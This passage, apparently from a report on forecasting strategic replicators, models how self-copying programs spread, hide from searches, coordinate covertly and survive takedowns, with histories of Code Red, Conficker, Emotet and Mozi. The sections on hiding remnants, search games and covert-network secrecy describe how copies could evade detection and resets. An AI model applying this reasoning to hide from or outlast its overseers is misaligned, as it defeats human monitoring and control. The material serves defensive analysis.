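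An invented example shows why size matters. Suppose an attacker with one unit of strength captures a hub with d units of protection with probability 1/(1 + d), and then takes every computer linked to it. The defender has one unit of protection and 100 computers. If the computers form a single star, the hub falls half the time, so an average of 50 computers survive. If they form two separate stars of 50, each hub gets half a unit and falls two thirds of the time when attacked, but the attacker can reach only one star, so an average of about 67 computers survive (50 + 50/3). Two stars are therefore better if every computer has the same value regardless of its connections.

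If instead the value comes from connecting to other computers, and grows with the square of a network's size, the single star is better. Splitting a network protects it against contagion but removes much of the value of connection. The single star is worth 10,000 if it survives, or 5,000 on average. The two small stars are worth 2,500 each, so together they are worth only 5,000 even without an attack, and the attack reduces their average to about 3,300.

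The best design also depends on whether captured nodes spread the attack. In a model by Dziubiński and Goyal (2012), the adversary eliminates nodes, as in the internet experiment. If protection is affordable and reliable, the best network is again sparse, with either the centre or every node protected. If protection is expensive compared with links, a dense network is best, with no hubs whose loss would break it up. Against a replicator, the extra links could spread infection.

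### When each owner pays for protection

Usually nobody designs the whole network, and each node's owner decides how much to spend on security. In *Network security and contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016) ask whether owners spend too little or too much. In their model, the more an owner spends, the more likely their node is to be immune. An infection starts at one node and spreads to every node it can reach without passing through an immune one.

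When an infection starts at a random computer, owners tend to spend too little on protection because they ignore the benefit to others. Suppose three computers, x, y and z, are connected in a row. If none is immune, an infection that starts at any of them reaches all three. If y is immune, x and z are each infected only when the infection starts there, so their risk falls from 1 to 1/3. Protecting y therefore prevents 1 + 2/3 + 2/3, or about 2.3, infections on average, but y's owner counts only the one prevented at y. Protecting x instead prevents about 1.7.

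Acemoglu and colleagues call a node like y, which every path between two others must pass through, a *gatekeeper*. Gatekeepers should invest the most for the good of the network, but an owner's incentive depends on how well other gatekeepers protect its node. When they invest more, the owner has less reason to invest.

A strategic attacker reverses this last effect. It looks at everybody's security and starts where it expects to cause the most infections, so one owner's investment can divert it to another. This gives the other owners a reason to invest more. Protection that would otherwise help the neighbours can therefore harm them, and owners may spend too much.

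The race is easiest to see with two unconnected computers. Let q be each computer's chance of being immune, and suppose this immunity costs q² and an infection costs 1. If one attack hits either computer at random, each owner minimises (1 − q)/2 + q² and chooses q = 0.25, which is also best for the two of them together. Now suppose the attacker chooses the less secure computer, or tosses a coin if they are equal. An owner who goes from 0.25 to 0.26 spends an extra 0.005 and sends the attack to the other computer, which saves an expected 0.375. The other owner then has the same incentive to go to 0.27. Each can keep raising q to exceed the other's, well beyond 0.25, although there will still be one attack.

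On a real network the two effects work against each other. In symmetric networks, where every node has the same position, owners always invest too little in protection under random attack. Acemoglu and colleagues find that they can invest too little or too much under strategic attack. A regulator who required everyone to spend more because worms had hit computers at random might therefore make some owners worse off against a replicator that picks its targets.

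### Metal detectors and hostage-taking

Researchers call it *displacement* when protecting one target leads attackers to switch to another target or another kind of attack. In the two-site example, an adversary facing no defences would attack A and cause a loss of 100. Ten units of defence at A would cut the loss from an attack there by 60, but the adversary attacks B instead and causes a loss of 80. The defences therefore reduce the loss by only 20, so displacement cancels two thirds of the apparent benefit.

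Walter Enders and Todd Sandler measured displacement in a 1993 study of transnational terrorism, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. US airports had begun screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. Enders and Sandler modelled several kinds of attack together to see whether one became more common as another declined. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations, kidnappings and other hostage-taking that did not involve aircraft. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced hostage sieges but increased assassinations in the long run.

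The evidence is indirect because it relies on the timing of the changes. The United States and Cuba also signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973, so metal detectors may not explain all of the decline. But an analyst who counted only hijackings would miss the attacks that replaced them and overestimate how much safer people were.

*How Does Terrorism Risk Vary Across Space And Time?* supports the assumption that terrorists weigh costs and benefits when they choose a target, using records of attacks in Israel from 1949 to 2004. Terrorists were more likely to strike places that were easy to reach from their bases or an international border, and places close to centres of government. A long period without an attack was a sign of lower risk for most towns but of higher risk for regional and national capitals.

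## How can a defender tell that a hiding replicator is gone?

Months without a detection at the end of an eradication campaign are also ambiguous, because the replicator may be gone or a *remnant* (a small surviving population) may be escaping the searches.

### What a failed search is worth

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence. Its strength depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that one search finds the replicator if it is there. Suppose a campaign ends with remnants on 500 of 1,000 islands, and each search has a detection probability of 0.2. Each search misses an existing remnant 80% of the time, so 20 searches in a row miss it with probability 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. After 20 searches, about 6 of the 500 occupied islands have a clean record, as do all 500 empty ones. An island with a clean record therefore has a chance of about 6 in 506, or 1%, of still having a remnant.

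Bayes' rule expresses this calculation for any numbers. If π is the chance of a remnant before the surveys and d is the detection probability, the chance after n surveys that find nothing is

P = π(1 − d)ⁿ / [π(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − π]

The result depends on the starting value π, which is a judgement. A defender who began 90% sure that a remnant existed would still put the chance at 9% after the same 20 surveys.

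### The pigs of Santa Cruz Island

Feral pigs had damaged the native vegetation of Santa Cruz Island, which covers about 250 square kilometres off the coast of California. *Island pig eradication completed*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that a two-year, $5 million programme had killed 5,036 pigs. The last confirmed death was in 2006, and the owners then monitored the island before announcing success. *Facing the dilemma at eradication's end*, which describes the same programme, asks how managers can know they have succeeded when the last animals are so hard to find.

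David Ramsey, John Parkes and Scott Morrison analysed the cull in 2009 with a catch-effort model. As Barron, Anderson and Parkes (2011) explain in *Evaluation of feral pig removal in Hawaiian preserves*, such models use the record of kills to estimate how many animals there were at the start. The principle is simple. If hunters put in the same effort in three successive periods and kill 2,500 pigs, then 1,250, then 625, each round of effort must remove half the pigs present. There were therefore 5,000 to begin with, and 625 are left. (These kills are invented.)

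If there were also 100 pigs that the hunters never found, the kills would still be 2,500, 1,250 and 625. The model would still give a starting population of 5,000 and miss the extra 100, because its estimate of catchability is based only on animals that hunters caught.

After the last known animal has gone, the defender has no more catches to analyse and has to rely on surveys that find nothing. In *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*, Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues (2010) separately estimated how many cats remained towards the end of a campaign that removed 57, and how much surveillance the managers needed after the last known cat was gone before they could declare success.

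### When to stop looking

*Declaring eradication of invasive species* (2009) describes two possible mistakes. A defender can declare success too early and let the remnant grow back unnoticed, or keep searching after the species has gone and waste money. Managers often follow a convention, such as stopping when the chance of a remnant falls below 1% or 5%. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Optimal eradication* (2006), call such thresholds arbitrary. They propose stopping when the expected cost of searching outweighs the expected benefit, and they derive the number of consecutive surveys that find nothing which minimises the total expected cost.

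A simplified version of the rule looks one survey ahead. Let a survey cost c, and let L be the loss that the defender avoids by finding the remnant now instead of after it has regrown. The next survey succeeds with probability P × d, so it is worth doing as long as

P × d × L > c

Suppose L is $5 million, the price of repeating the Santa Cruz programme, and a survey costs $10,000. With d = 0.2 and even prior odds, a defender should stop after 21 surveys that find nothing, when P is 0.9%. If the loss would be $50 million, the defender should continue to 31 surveys, when P is 0.1%. A 1% threshold is therefore about right for the $5 million loss but ten times too high for the $50 million loss.

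Regan and colleagues developed their theory for invasive plants, whose seeds can survive in the soil for years, so the theory also needs an estimate of how long the species can persist unseen. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* notes that persistence and detectability are often hard to estimate, so it uses the pattern of past sightings instead. Suppose people saw a plant five times in the first five years and never in the next five. If the plant were still there and as easy to see as before, the chance that all five sightings would fall in the first half is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, which suggests that the plant is gone. But a replicator that went into hiding after the fifth sighting would leave the same record.

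### A remnant that hides

Suppose half of the 500 remnants on the 1,000 islands hide, which lowers their detection probability from 0.2 to 0.02 per survey. After 20 surveys of each island, about 3 of the 250 ordinary remnants are still undiscovered. A hiding remnant has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of being missed every time, so about 167 of those 250 are undiscovered too. About 170 of the 670 islands with a clean record, or 25%, therefore still have a remnant, and nearly all of those remnants are hiding.

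Even a slight suspicion of hiding changes the answer, as the middle column of this table shows. The prior chance of a remnant is 50% throughout.

| Failed surveys | No remnant hides | 5% of remnants hide | Half of remnants hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7% | 12.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 4.2% | 25% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

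The error comes from using a single detection probability when there are two, not from Bayes' rule, which works in all three columns. If the surveys could never find a hiding remnant, the last column would level off at 33%, however many surveys the defender carried out.

With the same costs as before and half of the remnants hiding, the stopping rule implies that the defender should stop after 75 surveys, even though there is still a 10% chance of a remnant. Each further survey would have only a 0.2% chance of finding anything, which isn't worth $10,000. A replicator that hides well enough can therefore survive because further searching would cost more than it is expected to save.

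Defenders can estimate how much their searches miss by looking for something they know is there. Researchers ran such a test when they released a single rat on a New Zealand island. A network defender could plant harmless programs and count how many its scans find. But the result applies only to things that behave like the planted ones, and a hiding replicator may not.

### Searching for something that moves

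So far we have assumed that the probability of detecting the hiding remnant is fixed. A replicator that can observe the searches can hide better by reacting to them. Game theorists study this as a *search game*, in which one player chooses where to hide and the other chooses where to look.

Suppose a single copy is on one of ten computers, and the defender checks one computer a day, always in the same order. If the copy stays put, the defender finds it within ten days. But if it can move each night, it can go to the computer the defender has just checked and never be found. In that case, the defender learns nothing from twenty clean checks about whether the copy is still there.

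The defender can solve this by picking a computer at random each day. Wherever the copy goes, the defender then has a one-in-ten chance each day of checking the computer it is on. The chance of finding it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, within ten days and 88% within 20 days. The fixed order would work better against a copy that never moves. A defender able to check all ten computers at once would not have to choose between the two methods.

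The best random search sometimes checks one place more often than another. Suppose a daily check of the servers finds a copy hiding there 60% of the time, while a daily check of the laptops finds one hiding there only 20% of the time. A defender who thinks the copy is equally likely to be in either place should always check the servers, because that succeeds 30% of the time and checking the laptops succeeds 10% of the time. A copy that knows this will hide among the laptops, which the defender never checks.

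If the defender checks the laptops on three days in four, chosen at random, and the servers on the rest, the chance of finding the copy is 15% a day wherever it hides (0.75 × 0.2 for the laptops and 0.25 × 0.6 for the servers). No other mixture guarantees as much. The defender spends most of its effort where a search is least likely to succeed, because otherwise the copy would hide there all the time.

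### Resetting without looking

A defender can also clean a computer without knowing whether anything is on it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies how often this is worth doing. In the game, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a computer or a password. Either can take control at any time by making a move, but a player finds out who had control only when it moves. Each player's benefit is the share of time it controls the resource, minus an amount for each move it makes.

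Measuring costs in time is convenient. If the cost of an attack is k = 10 days, the attack is worth making only if it brings more than ten days of control on average.

Suppose the defender resets the computer at regular intervals of length T, and the attacker doesn't know the dates. An attack then falls, on average, halfway between two resets, so the attacker keeps control for T/2 on average. The attacker loses if T/2 is less than k, that is, if the defender resets more often than once every 2k.

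The same result follows from the players' rates. If the defender resets at rate r and the attacker attacks at a rate a that is no higher, the attacker's benefit per unit of time is

a/(2r) − ka = a × (1/(2r) − k)

Once r exceeds 1/(2k), the bracket is negative and the attacker's best rate of attack is zero. Attacking more often than the defender resets doesn't help either, because many of the extra attacks hit a computer the attacker already controls.

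With k = 10 days, the critical interval is 20 days. If the defender resets every 30 days, an attack brings an average of 15 days of control, which is more than k. If the defender resets every 15 days, an attack brings an average of only 7.5 days, which is less than k, so the attacker does better not to attack.

Here the defender gains by committing first. Suppose a reset and an attack both cost k. If the players choose their rates simultaneously, in equilibrium both move at the rate 1/(2k). Each then controls the resource half of the time, but the cost of its moves cancels the gain, so both have a benefit of zero. If the defender instead announces a rate just above 1/(2k), the attacker drops out. The defender then resets only slightly more often but has the resource all the time, which raises its benefit from zero to nearly one half. When both players move at regular intervals, van Dijk and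 colleagues find that deterrence is the defender's best plan unless a reset costs more than about 1.9 times as much as an attack.

Regular resets are much weaker if the attacker learns the time of the last reset whenever it makes a move. It can then work out the whole schedule and attack immediately after each reset, so it controls the computer for the full interval T instead of half of it. To deter this attacker, the defender has to reset more often than once every k, which is 10 days in the example. With resets every 15 days, the attacker would control the computer almost all the time.

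Random timing helps here too. If a reset is equally likely at every moment, knowing when the last one happened does not help predict the next. According to the equations in *FlipIt*, if random resets average one every 15 days, the attacker's best response is to attack about every 34 days, which gives it control of the computer 39% of the time. The defender has control the other 61% of the time, with the same number of resets. Van Dijk and colleagues also simulated a defender who waits for a fixed time after each reset before the random period begins. This raised the defender's benefit by 15% to 140%, depending on the costs.

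All of this requires resets that take little work. Van Dijk and colleagues are interested in virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, partly because restoring one from a clean image takes much less work than rebuilding a physical machine. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply the game to virtual machines and to changing passwords and encryption keys.

### Resets in a network

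A replicator complicates the game because it can return from a neighboring computer. The basic game has only one resource, and Laszka, Horvath and colleagues (2014) set out to extend it to several in *FlipThem*. Suppose the effort of breaking into a network is worth 10 days of control to a replicator, but the effort of copying itself from one computer to the next is worth only one. To deter the copying, the defender has to reset computers more often than every 2 days, instead of every 20. Resetting the whole network at once would force the replicator to break in again, as long as no copy survived elsewhere.

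*A Game Theoretical Method for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Malware Dissemination Prevention* (Spyridopoulos, Maraslis and colleagues) combines FlipIt's way of counting gains and costs with the SIR and SIS models. It treats the whole network as the resource and the infected computers as the attacker's share, since a worm takes over only part of a network at a time. The attacker sets the infection rate, and the defender sets the patching and removal rates.

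Adding routine resets to the SIS model shows how they change the value of hiding. In the earlier example, hiding cut transmission from 3 to 1.5 per week and clearance from 1 to 0.25. Now let the defender also reset every host at random times, whether or not it looks infected. These resets add the same amount to the clearance rate in both cases:

| Average resets per host per week | R0 if the replicator spreads openly | R0 if it hides |
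|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.86 |

If the defender resets computers more than once every two weeks, the replicator does better to spread openly than to hide. This is because resets remove unnoticed infections just as well as noticed ones. But resets work only if the system image and the backups are clean, and they don't reach computers the defender doesn't control.

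### What hiding costs

Hiding has significant drawbacks for a replicator even without routine resets. A dormant copy does little for whoever released it, and it isn't permanent, because people replace computers and reinstall their software for their own reasons. If that happens to 5% of computers each month, 100 dormant copies will fall to about 54 in a year and 5 in five years. To keep up their numbers, the surviving copies have to replace losses at the same rate, and each attempt to make a new copy gives the defender something to detect.

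A remnant that never spreads therefore becomes less likely to exist as time passes. In the example where surveys couldn't find a hiding remnant, the chance that one existed levelled off at 33%. If that remnant were a single copy on an ordinary computer, five years of replacements would lower the chance to about 1.5% without any searching.

Copies that want to act together may have to communicate, which can expose them. In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) look for the network of contacts that best balances secrecy against efficiency in covert organisations such as terrorist groups.

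Secrecy is the share of members who are likely to stay unexposed when surveillance finds one of them. Let p be the chance that surveillance of a member detects any particular one of that member's links. For a network of n members with m links, the software documentation *R/secrecy.R* gives the formula

S = (n² − n − 2pm)/n²

In a group of ten, a star network has 9 links because nine members communicate only with a central one. A complete network, in which everyone communicates with everyone else, has 45. A simple measure of efficiency is 1 divided by the average number of steps between two members. Multiplying secrecy by efficiency balances the two aims.

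| | Efficiency | Secrecy if p = 0.25 | Secrecy if p = 0.75 | Product if p = 0.25 | Product if p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.556 | 0.855 | 0.765 | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| Complete network | 1 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.675 | 0.225 |

Lindelauf and colleagues prove that when surveillance is equally likely to find any member, the best possible network is either the complete network or the star. The complete network is better when p, the probability of detecting a link, is below 0.5, and the star is better when p is above 0.5. The two are equal at p = 0.5.

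That condition favors the star. If p = 0.75, finding an outer member exposes fewer than two of the ten members on average, but finding the central one exposes nearly eight, and the central member is probably easier to find because it communicates with everybody. When Lindelauf and colleagues let the risk of exposure depend on a member's position, the best network becomes a ring with some extra links, or a wheel. An earlier version of their study, from 2008, calls these "cellular-like networks".

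Evidence from real groups doesn't settle which network structure secrecy favours. Everton and Cunningham report in *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment* that some researchers expect secrecy to make networks sparse and decentralised, while others expect dense and centralised ones. Crossley notes in *Strengths and vulnerabilities* that real covert networks vary in structure. Gutfraind (2010) finds in *Optimizing topological cascade resilience based on the structure of terrorist networks* that terrorist and guerrilla networks are unusually resistant to cascades, in which the loss of one member brings down others.

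Software copies may be able to avoid part of the trade-off. Human conspirators have to discuss their plans, but copies of a program can carry the same instructions from the start, like the malware that goes quiet at a time its author calculated in advance. These copies can act together without any links between them, but without links they can't respond to one another's discoveries.

### Can every copy keep quiet?

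To stay hidden, a population also needs every copy to avoid giving itself away. If each copy has a 1% chance of giving itself away in a month, 60 copies have a 55% chance of all staying hidden for the month, and 1,000 copies have almost no chance. For 1,000 copies to have a 90% chance, each copy's monthly risk must be no more than about 1 in 10,000. Even then, they have only a 30% chance of all staying hidden for a year.

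Some copies may also have a reason to spread even when doing so could expose the others. Suppose there are 100 copies, and each one that spreads gains 2 units but adds one percentage point to the chance that defenders discover the whole population. If that happens, every copy loses 10 units. Spreading therefore reduces a copy's own expected payoff by only 0.1 units through the added risk, but reduces the others' by a total of 9.9. If each copy maximizes only its own payoff, all of them will spread, discovery will be certain, and each will end up 8 units worse off than if none had spread. Overfishing is the same kind of problem, since each fisher gains from a larger catch but all of them share the loss.

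Copies that all want the same total result would stay quiet, because each would count the full loss of 10 against its gain of 2. But this works only if the shared aim survives copying. If 999 copies stay quiet while one loses its restraint through some error and doubles its numbers every week, after ten weeks there will be 1,024 unrestrained copies, more than the quiet ones. Selection favours copies that spread, even when their spreading endangers the whole population, so restraint lasts only if copying is very accurate or the other copies can stop the defectors.

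The defender needs to find only one copy to know that the replicator is still there. If a survey has a 2% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, it has an 18% chance of finding at least one of ten and a 70% chance of finding at least one of 60. The detection probability of 0.02 in the earlier example is therefore realistic only for a very small remnant, or for one whose copies all hide in the same way, so that a survey that misses one misses them all. If the copies do all hide in the same way, a defender who catches one and works out how it escaped the surveys may be able to find the others, because they have the same weakness.

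## What happened when people steered worms and botnets against defenders?

The closest historical test of a strategic replicator is malware whose developers watched the defenders and released new versions in response. The malware itself only made copies and did none of the planning.

### A worm that nobody steered

Nobody steered Code Red, and a very simple model described its spread well. Its first version appeared on 13 July 2001 and infected few machines, because a bug made all the copies try the same sequences of internet addresses. A corrected version, in which each copy picked its own random addresses, began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30 and a peak of more than 2,000 new infections per minute.

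Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, posted an equation for the outbreak to a security mailing list that night, calling it "late night, hasty math". Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, give the finished version, which is the SI model with one fitted rate, K, the number of vulnerable servers that each infected server finds per hour at the start. The best fit was K = 1.8, so infections initially doubled every 23 minutes. If the worm started on one server at 10:00 and 360,000 were vulnerable, the equation predicts that half were infected by about 17:06. The curve that Staniford and colleagues fitted to the worm's traffic gives 16:54.

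The model worked because its assumptions were nearly true. Every copy ran the same code and chose addresses at random, so each copy's chance of success depended only on how many vulnerable servers were left.

The equation fit less well later in the day. It predicts that the number of infected servers levels off near the maximum, but the worm's traffic fell in the last few hours before midnight. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, attribute the fall to two factors the equation omits. People were patching, filtering and disconnecting machines, and the worm's own traffic was congesting routers and slowing its spread. By their model's estimate, the worm had infected about 60% of the vulnerable servers online by 19:00, whereas Staniford and colleagues had concluded that it had found nearly all of them. Data from the morning alone could not have shown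 which estimate was right, because both models fit the early growth well.

At midnight UTC the worm stopped spreading, as its author had programmed it to. Zou and colleagues point out that no epidemic model can predict such a stop, so someone has to read the code. Even the code wasn't enough to predict everything that happened, because computers with inaccurate clocks kept the worm alive until 1 August, when its program allowed it to spread again.

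When the worm returned, K was only about 0.7. The code hadn't changed, so Staniford and colleagues could attribute the drop to the defenders. K is proportional to the number of vulnerable servers, so that number had fallen to a little under 40% of its July level. The same drop would be much harder to interpret in a worm that could slow itself down.

### Conficker's author and the defenders

Conficker's author kept changing it. It appeared in November 2008, a few weeks after Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited, and it built one of the largest botnets (networks of infected computers under one operator's control) on record. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites one security firm's estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The history refers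 to a single author but says there may have been several.

The author needed a way to send new instructions to the infected computers. In the first version of the worm, each computer generated the same list of 250 internet domains every day and tried to contact them all. The author had to register only one of these domains to reach the botnet, whereas defenders had to block all 250 to cut it off. But researchers soon worked out how the worm generated the list, which let them register the domains before the author did.

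The Rendon Group's account gives the main moves on each side:

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2008 | The author releases version A. |
| 29 December 2008 | The author releases version B, which also spreads through USB drives and weak passwords. |
| 12 February 2009 | The defenders announce their working group, having registered every domain for the next ten days. |
| 16 February 2009 | Version B++ appears. It can receive updates without contacting a listed domain. |
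| 4 March 2009 | Researchers identify version C, which will generate 50,000 domains a day from 1 April and lets infected computers update one another directly. |
| 1 April 2009 | The defenders block the whole of the new list. |
| 7 April 2009 | The author uses the direct connections to send out version E, which installs other malware. |

Several of these changes look like responses to particular defences. For example, version A looked up the location of computers in an online file. After researchers shut off access to the file, version B carried its own copy. B++ came only four days after the defenders' announcement, but the author may have started work on it earlier, since a news site had reported on 6 February that two companies planned to register Conficker's domains. Some members of the working group also suspected that the author was reading their mailing list.

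Version C gave the defenders a much bigger task. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), which calls this version D, says the new list at first seemed "like an impossible hurdle". The list had 50,000 domains a day across about 110 zones, most of them national ones such as .in for India. The defenders had to win over registries in more than 100 countries in under a month. Most cooperated, but some replied that they needed a court order or that their national rules didn't allow it.

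The longer list had a drawback for the author too, because each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 domains. Suppose the defenders overlook one domain in 10,000 and the author registers every one they miss. With the old list, they miss one about every 40 days, and the author can then reach the whole botnet. With the new list, they have 200 times as many domains to block and miss about five a day, but only 1% of the computers try any given one. On average, the share of the botnet that the author can reach on a given day only doubles, from 2.5% to about 5%.

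Some members of the working group therefore thought that the list was a decoy meant to waste their time, and that the direct connections were the real threat. Later events fit that view. Little happened on 1 April, when press coverage peaked, but a week later the worm's author used the direct connections to reach computers running version C. A defender who counted only blocked domains would have missed this and recorded a complete success. Enders and Sandler found a similar displacement after airports installed metal detectors.

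Some machines had upgraded to version C by 5 March, and more followed on 10 and 17 March, when the defenders failed to register two domains. In all, nearly a million computers received version C. But the defenders kept control of the domains that versions A and B used, so the author could not reach most of the botnet.

Version E, the last the author released, installed a program that sold fake anti-virus software. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) say in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that close to a million people bought the software, at $50 to $100 each. The author may have stopped because that income was enough, or because the publicity was frightening. The Rendon Group also mentions a theory that the whole botnet was a diversion. A forecaster who had seen five versions appear in under five months would have had good reason to expect a sixth.

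Between updates, Conficker's behaviour was as fixed as Code Red's. Researchers who read version C's code in March knew which day it would switch to the new list of domains and which domains would be on it. But they could not have predicted from version B that version C was coming, or from version C that the author would soon stop updating it.

### Six years of clean-up

Blocking the domains cut the author off but left the computers infected. The computers kept contacting the domains every day, and the defenders directed this traffic to *sinkholes*, servers that record each contact. Asghari and colleagues used these records, from February 2009 to September 2014, to measure how quickly 62 countries cleaned up. Infection data usually reflect the attacker's moves as well as the defender's, but Conficker's operators had abandoned it by this time, so the numbers mostly reflected clean-up.

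The sinkholes recorded the infected computers' internet addresses, which can change. In Germany an address typically changed every 24 hours, while in the Netherlands a subscriber could keep the same one for months. A weekly count of addresses would therefore have made the infection in Germany look far larger than it was, so Asghari and colleagues used the average number of addresses per hour. This leaves out computers that are switched off, but that doesn't matter for measuring how fast the number of infected computers is falling.

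They first tried the SIR model. It fitted the data reasonably well, but it leaves out reinfection, which was a serious problem for some companies. For some countries, quite different combinations of its parameters also fitted equally well. Asghari and colleagues say this wouldn't matter for predicting an outbreak but rules out using the parameters to judge a country's policies. They switched to a curve that describes the trend without explaining it. Infections follow logistic growth up to a peak of height H at time tP, and after that

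infections = He^(−γ(t − tP))

where γ is the decay rate per week. The curve accounted for at least 95% of the variation in every country. In the median country γ was 0.009, so infections fell by 37% a year. They fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest.

A steady percentage decline makes the end very distant. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Extending the curves gives these times:

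| Decline per year | Time to halve | Time for a million infections to fall to one |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.7 years | 53 years |
| 37% | 1.5 years | 30 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 20 years |

These figures show how sensitive the end date is, but they are not reliable forecasts. The data cover less than four years of decline, and the last infected machines are unlikely to be typical. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some may be forgotten devices with built-in computers, which nobody would think to clean. However, hardware also breaks, which removes infections without any cleaning.

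The decay rate γ also depends on new infections, because Conficker could still spread with nobody in charge. It equals the rate of cleaning minus the rate of new infection. If owners cleaned 1.5% of infected machines a week while the worm replaced 0.6%, the botnet would shrink by 0.9% a week, just as it would if owners cleaned 0.9% and the worm infected no new machines. The botnet would shrink faster in the first case if everybody installed the patch, but the rate of decline alone doesn't show which case applies.

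Several governments, including those of Germany, Japan and Australia, had tried to speed up the clean-up with national campaigns, in which internet providers were meant to warn customers with infected computers and help them remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that this worked. Decay rates in these countries did not differ significantly from those elsewhere (p = 0.54), although a test on so few countries could miss a modest effect. The German campaign also started after much of the country's response to Conficker had taken place. Staff of the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed the sinkhole data on to internet providers, but the providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous.

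The computers' owners were part of the difficulty. Two North American providers that did contact their customers said some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests people with infected computers were slower than average to replace them.

Differences between countries before the clean-up mattered much more. A country's level of technological development and its rate of software piracy explained 78% of the variation in peak infection levels, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software.

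The machines still infected with Conficker were also a risk. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's records with those of GameoverZeus, a newer botnet that its operators were still fighting to keep. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus also appeared in the Conficker records, or 6% when compared day by day. Both figures are high, since each botnet had infected only a small percentage of broadband subscribers. Infections left by an abandoned replicator can therefore help identify hosts that another could easily infect.

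### Do takedowns last?

Conficker's operators never regained control of versions A and B, so that takedown lasted. However, defenders had to maintain it because the infected computers kept generating new domains. By the time of The Rendon Group's account, the defenders had blocked several million of them and were registering domains months in advance.

An earlier attempt failed when the money ran out. Late in 2008, a hosting company's servers were taken offline, which cut off the operators of Srizbi, a botnet that sent a large share of the world's spam. FireEye, a security firm, then registered the domains that Srizbi's computers would contact next, but it had to stop after about two weeks, and the operators took the botnet back.

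Emotet returned through another botnet. Criminals had used Emotet to install other malware, and the US Department of Justice said that it had infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. On 27 January 2021, Europol announced that police in eight countries had taken control of its servers. The police then sent the infected computers an update that removed the malware on 25 April, something Conficker's defenders could not do. In mid-November 2021, researchers saw a new version of Emotet arriving on computers that belonged to the TrickBot botnet, which had survived an attempt to shut it down a year earlier.

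Standard epidemic models don't account for such a return, because in both SIS and SIR new infections come only from existing ones, so once infections reach zero they stay there. Emotet could start again from almost nothing because people still had the code and could pay for access to computers that others had infected. Conficker's operators, by contrast, didn't return even though millions of computers were still infected, so the number of infected computers was a poor guide to whether a botnet would come back.

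DanaBot later followed the same course as Emotet. In May 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against 16 people over DanaBot, which it said had infected more than 300,000 computers and caused at least $50 million in damage. Investigators seized its servers as part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against botnets. Six months later, the security company Zscaler reported a new version of DanaBot running on new servers.

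But a botnet can survive without anyone controlling it. Mozi, which appeared in 2019, infects routers, video recorders and other household devices. Its copies pass instructions and malware directly to one another, so it has no central server for police to seize. In late 2023, somebody sent the network an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program, and many people considered the botnet dead. Nobody knows for certain who sent the update, but it may have been Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities.

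Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen looked for the botnet in 2025 and, in *MoZombie*, reported an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. Earlier researchers had counted about 17,000 in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. Nobody seemed to be controlling it. Over ten months, Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions of the malware and no new instructions, and the most recent weakness it exploited dated from 2022. Many of the devices were still trying to report to a website that was offline.

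An ordinary SIS model can account for this. The average infection lasted about two days, so the daily count could stay level only if Mozi was infecting several thousand devices every day. Removing infections doesn't change that process unless it also makes the devices immune. Suppose a defender cleaned 99% of the infected devices overnight without fixing their weaknesses. In an SIS model with R0 = 3 and two-day infections, the number of infected devices would return to 90% of its original level within a week. Mozi may have recovered more slowly, since the measurements begin more than a year after the update and don't show how far the population fell.

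The fixed-behaviour model was right in this case, unlike the people who expected a permanent takedown. Forecasters need to know why an infection might return, because patching the devices would have stopped Mozi but not Emotet, whose operators could find other machines to infect.

Changes in infection counts can also be misleading. In September 2025, Mozi infections in Pakistan rose sharply, and one internet provider went from 4 infected addresses to 1,014. A defender who believed the botnet still had operators might have taken this for a new campaign. Mohammed and colleagues think it more likely that someone connected a batch of old, insecure devices.

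Mozi's network has also developed something like a command structure without anyone planning it. Each device keeps a list of the addresses of others that respond reliably, so the few that are always switched on end up on most lists. In one measurement, 83 devices, or 0.02% of the network, appeared on the lists of 71% of the others. Removing them might damage the network more than cleaning thousands of ordinary devices.

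These cases don't show how often takedowns fail, because researchers tend to study botnets that were unusually large or hard to shut down. Simple curves closely matched early growth and the slow decline of an abandoned botnet. But in none of these cases would a curve have given a usable date for the last infection, and whether a takedown lasted depended on factors the curves leave out.

### Does it matter that the operators could be arrested?

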